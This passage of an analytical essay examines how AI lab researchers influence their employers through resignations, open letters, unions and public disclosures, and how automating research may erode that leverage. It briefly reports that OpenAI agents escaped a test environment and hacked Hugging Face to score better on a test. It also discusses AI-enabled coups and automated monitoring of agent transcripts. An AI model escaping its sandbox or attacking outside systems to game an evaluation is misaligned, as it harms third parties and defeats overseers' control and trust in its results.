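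Three DeepMind researchers then resigned over the military work. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety and had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, left in June. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left later that month. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings and that its models were "not robust enough". Google answered that it reviews all such contracts against its policies and AI principles. There is no sign that Google changed the contract after any of them left.

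### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

Researchers who object to how a lab handles safety face a different problem, because they often want the lab to do more and have no single contract to oppose. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024.

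Publicly, Sutskever left on friendly terms. Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised. Other safety researchers, including Kokotajlo, had left in the preceding months.

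OpenAI broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. If he hoped resigning would win his colleagues more resources, it had the opposite effect, at least at first, because they lost the two people senior enough to bargain for them. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for advanced AI, also left, and the company broke up his team too.

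But eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board announced the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. The timing suggests that public criticism at least made the board act sooner. It is weak evidence of anything more, because OpenAI announced in the same statement that it had begun training its next frontier model, and it might have wanted a committee for that anyway. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, so at first the executives did not have to answer to an independent body.

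### A letter that executives signed

"Pacing the Frontier" was the largest joint statement by AI company employees since the revolt at OpenAI. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. But the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

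The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, without asking any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause. Because the request required no immediate change from the labs, they could easily endorse it. In the statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause almost two months before the letter.

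Employees also risked little by signing alongside their own chief executive, so the 1,200 signatures are weaker evidence of what staff would do for the cause than the 600 at Google, where managers wanted the contract.

The letter does not explain OpenAI's pauses in training. By 30 July Altman had already said that a security breach had forced the company to pause. Earlier that month OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on the test. The pauses in August and September also followed security incidents, and their timing alone does not show that the signatories caused them.

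The letter could still make later protests more effective. Its signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which means C is too high for any one lab while its competitors carry on. An agreement binding every lab would lower C for each, and researchers who then asked their own leaders for more caution would be more likely to get it. Some signatories want this kind of coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and called for labs to coordinate to slow the race.

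### What people can reveal when they leave

Three departures in five months cannot have slowed Gemini's development much. If Turner, Kirsch and Liguori influenced Google by leaving, they did so through what they told other people. The best evidence for this is a dispute over whether they could speak at all.

Some of DeepMind's British contracts banned researchers for life from criticising the company. Kirsch objected to the clause in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September 2026 and said nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He published the clause on 21 October, after resigning, and Liguori described the same ban to the BBC that day. Colleagues checked their own contracts, and dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform.

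On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond a person's employment. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that existing contracts stayed the same, and that current employees told the Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too. Steinhorn writes that Google is looking into this, but she gives no source.

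Kirsch made the same complaint twice, first privately as an employee and then publicly after leaving. The lab conceded only after the public complaint, nine days later. This is good evidence that publicity mattered, though the lab also had little to lose by dropping the clause, especially if a British court would have refused to enforce it.

Kirsch and Liguori had resigned over the military contracts, on which Google conceded nothing. The Pentagon deal would have cost Google far more to abandon. It had also been in the news since April, so their resignations revealed little new about it. The clause, by contrast, surprised even people who had signed it. A resignation probably has more effect when it exposes something that colleagues or the public did not know.

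Departures can also bring colleagues into a protest. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that Liguori was unhappy about Project Nimbus but did not know what to do until a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with union organisers at DeepMind. She stayed for another year and helped to organise a demonstration outside the office. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. When she resigned, the organisers lost an active member, as Hirschman would have predicted. But employees told Steinhorn that the publicity may have made DeepMind's managers more careful in dealing with the union.

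Former employees can also inform legislators. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. Legislators could make rules for every lab, but they may take years to act, or never act.

Whistleblower laws affect whether a researcher has to resign before she can speak. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that prevents a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health and safety or a similar failure. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who manage the risks of the most powerful AI models if they report a catastrophic danger to managers or the authorities.

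Neither law clearly protects someone who thinks that a lawful contract is immoral or that a lab is moving too fast. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind complained in June 2024 that whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks of AI are still unregulated. Broader protection would let more researchers report a problem and keep their jobs, so their knowledge of the lab would not go out of date as it does for people who leave.

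### Concessions that nobody reports

The recorded cases are a poor guide to how often staff succeed. Leaders who change a plan to keep their researchers rarely announce it, because that would encourage more threats to quit. Employees who win an argument in private have no reason to publicise it either, while those who lose may resign and talk to reporters.

Suppose a lab's leaders quietly drop eight plans because they expect good researchers to quit over them. They go ahead with four others, staff write open letters against all four, and the leaders then drop one. Outsiders would see staff win one dispute in four, even though expected departures and an open letter had stopped nine of the twelve plans.

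The record can also overstate employees' influence. Employees who expect to lose may never object, and those cases go unrecorded, just as the quiet concessions do. And leaders may present a decision they had already made as a response to their staff.

Turner's resignation gives a rare view of how a dispute unfolds before it becomes public. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the kind of deal it later signed. If Google had not signed, the public would probably never have heard that anyone objected. The assurance may have kept some employees from organising or resigning until the contract was in place.

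### Stopping work without quitting

After she resigned, Liguori concluded that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," HR NEWS quotes her as saying. Strikers can hurt a lab without giving up their jobs or unvested equity, unless the company dismisses them. DeepMind employees have discussed "research strikes", in which they would refuse only the work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini.

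DeepMind staff have also tried to form the first recognised union at a frontier lab. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition for their union and a second one, Unite. Only existing union members took part, as Google pointed out in a statement quoted in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, although Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) described it as a vote by the UK staff. The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries using its AI and to restore its promise on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

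DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. Employees came away from the talks feeling that managers did not take them seriously. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December the London staff expected to vote soon, and Steinhorn said the union would represent 1,200 people.

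A union that won the ballot might still have no right to negotiate over military contracts. DeepMind argues that bargaining would cover only matters such as hours and holiday pay, and Semafor noted that British law limits unions' influence to things like working conditions. The right to refuse work on moral grounds may be the demand that fits those limits best, because it concerns what an employer can require of each employee. If Google granted it, a researcher could refuse work she objects to without resigning, although Google could still give that work to someone else.

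## Will researchers keep this power as AI does more of the research?

If a researcher refuses a task, her lab may soon be able to give it to an AI system instead of a colleague. A threat to quit works only while leaders need the people making it, so automation could eventually end this check on them. In late 2026 labs still relied on people to choose research questions and judge results. Researchers who do this well have probably lost little of their power so far, while those who mainly write code have probably lost more.

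### How automation weakens a walkout

A walkout hurts a lab because work stops, and it hurts less if AI systems can continue it. Automation also reduces the number of people who must cooperate with a contested decision. Suppose releasing a model takes 100 people, and 30 of them think the model is unsafe. If the other 70 can't do the work alone, the 30 can stop the release by refusing to work on it. If AI systems take over most of the work and the release takes only ten people, the leaders can pick them from the 70 who don't object.

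Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a general version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have needed help from soldiers, officials and others, and some have failed because too many refused. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle, especially if their developers had made them loyal to a few leaders. A dispute over safety testing is far less extreme than a coup, but it could go the same way if leaders can replace researchers who refuse with AI systems that comply. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, but they are much less likely to train them to refuse to carry out their own executives' lawful decisions.

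Researchers are also hard to replace because they know how their lab's tools work. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are making that knowledge easier to get. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff find coding agents especially good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one ended its sessions. A recruit who can ask an agent should need less time to replace someone who has left.

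Outside offers could also shrink if rival labs automate their research, since they would have less reason to hire everyone who quits. Microsoft's offer in November 2023 made OpenAI employees' threat to quit credible because it covered the whole staff. A company with capable enough AI systems might have wanted only a few dozen of them.

### Why the people who remain may matter more

A mostly automated process still depends on the steps that people do. Suppose a project takes 80 days of coding and 20 days of deciding what to test and whether to trust the results. If AI systems did the coding instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a limit on speedup that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If the people doing that remaining work left, the project would stop, even though AI systems did 80% of the original work.

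Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude, the company's AI model, was producing much more code. OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit future progress. Until AI systems can do those tasks, each departure may set a lab back more than before, because a researcher who directs a dozen agents produces more than one who writes all her own code.

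A smaller group can also act together more easily. In the earlier example, an OpenAI employee was deciding whether to sign the November 2023 letter. The letter was worth $1.2 million to her, but her own signature contributed only about $1,600 because 770 people could sign. If the letter needed only ten signatures, hers would contribute $120,000. That is more than the $100,000 she stood to lose on average by signing early, so she would be willing to go first.

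But a small group is easier to buy off. Paying ten people an extra $10 million each costs $100 million, while paying 1,000 people an extra $10 million each costs $10 billion. The leaders also choose who holds the essential jobs and can favour people who agree with them.

Researchers get little power from doing an indispensable task if many others could do it. Code review is an example, because engineers who no longer write code could do it, and Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change. Far fewer people are good at deciding which experiments are worth running, so those who are will probably have more power.

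Agents might also make it harder for staff to organise, because researchers who seldom need each other's help may have more trouble learning who would leave with them. One Anthropic employee said working life used to run on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours.

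### What the labs' figures measure

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its records have gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

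Lines of code are a poor measure of how much a lab needs its engineers. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers also still directed and reviewed the work, so Anthropic could not have lost 80% of them and carried on as before.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not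 reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even if the ratings are right, the index does not show how easily the lab could replace the supervisors. If any competent engineer could supervise these tasks, a walkout by the current supervisors would cause only a short delay.

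In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify the successes and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

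By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. But leaders make many of those decisions themselves, so OpenAI's statement does not show how many researchers they need.

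Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees knew the work well, but people whose influence depends on being needed are not neutral judges of whether a model could replace them or their colleagues.

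### Can AI systems replace research judgement?

AI systems do best when someone else has set a measurable goal. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

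Agents did much worse when the goal was less clear. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. Toner, the former OpenAI director, co-authored the study.

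The agents did all the engineering the research needed, including running hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, often after small tests that could not settle whether those aims were achievable. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

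Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written what they were reading. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results suggest that in mid-2026 a lab could have replaced much of a researcher's engineering more easily than her judgement about what to try next.

Anthropic has tested that judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful next step, and asked its models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about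 20% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this judgement a lab needs. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, a lab could lose many of its most original researchers and still improve its models for some time.

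The newest independent evidence suggests that researchers and AI systems still mostly work together. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research and development, but was very unsure of that share. Researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

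Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had found AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

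No study has measured how automation affects the bargaining power of a lab's staff. All these figures are for AI systems working under human direction, and a walkout would remove the people who direct them.

OpenAI's security restrictions in August offer only a distant comparison, because the company restricted a model rather than lost staff. It limited work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research environments. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. If one team walked out, leaders could similarly reduce the loss by moving its computers to other projects.

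### The leaders' condition with AI included

Leaders should give way when p × L, the probability of a walkout times the loss it would cause, is greater than C, the cost of changing course. Automation changes L. Let V be the loss if nobody continued the leavers' work, a the share of that loss that AI systems could prevent, and R the cost of using them to do so. Then leaders give way when

p × [(1 − a) × V + R] > C

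The share a can be much lower than the share of tasks that AI systems can do. If AI systems can do 80% of the tasks but the project cannot continue without the other 20%, a may be close to zero.

In the earlier example, a walkout would cost the lab $500 million, the leaders put its probability at 30%, and the delay staff wanted would cost $100 million. The table shows how automation could change the result.

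| Situation | Loss from a walkout | Expected loss | Cost of the delay | Should the leaders give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cannot replace anyone | $500 million | $150 million | $100 million | Yes |
| AI systems do most tasks, but the project stops without the leavers | $500 million | $150 million | $100 million | Yes |
| The same, at a lab that earns twice as much from each month's work | $1 billion | $300 million | $200 million | Yes |
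| AI systems prevent half the loss, at a cost of $20 million | $270 million | $81 million | $100 million | No |
| AI systems prevent 90% of the loss, at a cost of $20 million | $70 million | $21 million | $100 million | No |

When AI systems prevent half the loss from a walkout, staff can still win by making their threat more believable. The leaders should give way once they think a walkout is more than about 37% likely. When AI systems prevent 90% of the loss, the leaders would lose less from even a certain walkout than from the delay, so no threat to withdraw work is enough. In this example, that happens once AI systems prevent more than 84% of the loss.

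As research becomes more productive, a lab loses more when its researchers walk out. This helps staff who want the lab to give up something of fixed value, such as a military contract, as long as the lab still cannot work without them. It does not by itself help staff who want a delay, because the lab also loses more from delaying.

Even if AI systems did all of a lab's research, departures could still harm it. People who leave can tell the public what they know, testify to legislators or help a competitor. In May 2024, OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements after publicity, not after a shortage of labour.

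However, they could object only to decisions they knew about, and automation may leave fewer people who know what the lab is doing. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that one of the company's monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

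How automation affects a lab's leadership also depends on who controls the AI systems. If OpenAI's directors could have kept the lab running with AI systems in November 2023, they might have refused to reinstate Altman even after 747 employees had signed the letter threatening to quit. But the directors would have needed computers, which Microsoft controlled, and people willing to run the systems for them. Executives direct that work every day, while the directors had little or no staff of their own. Automation is therefore more likely to free chief executives from depending on researchers than to help boards dismiss them.
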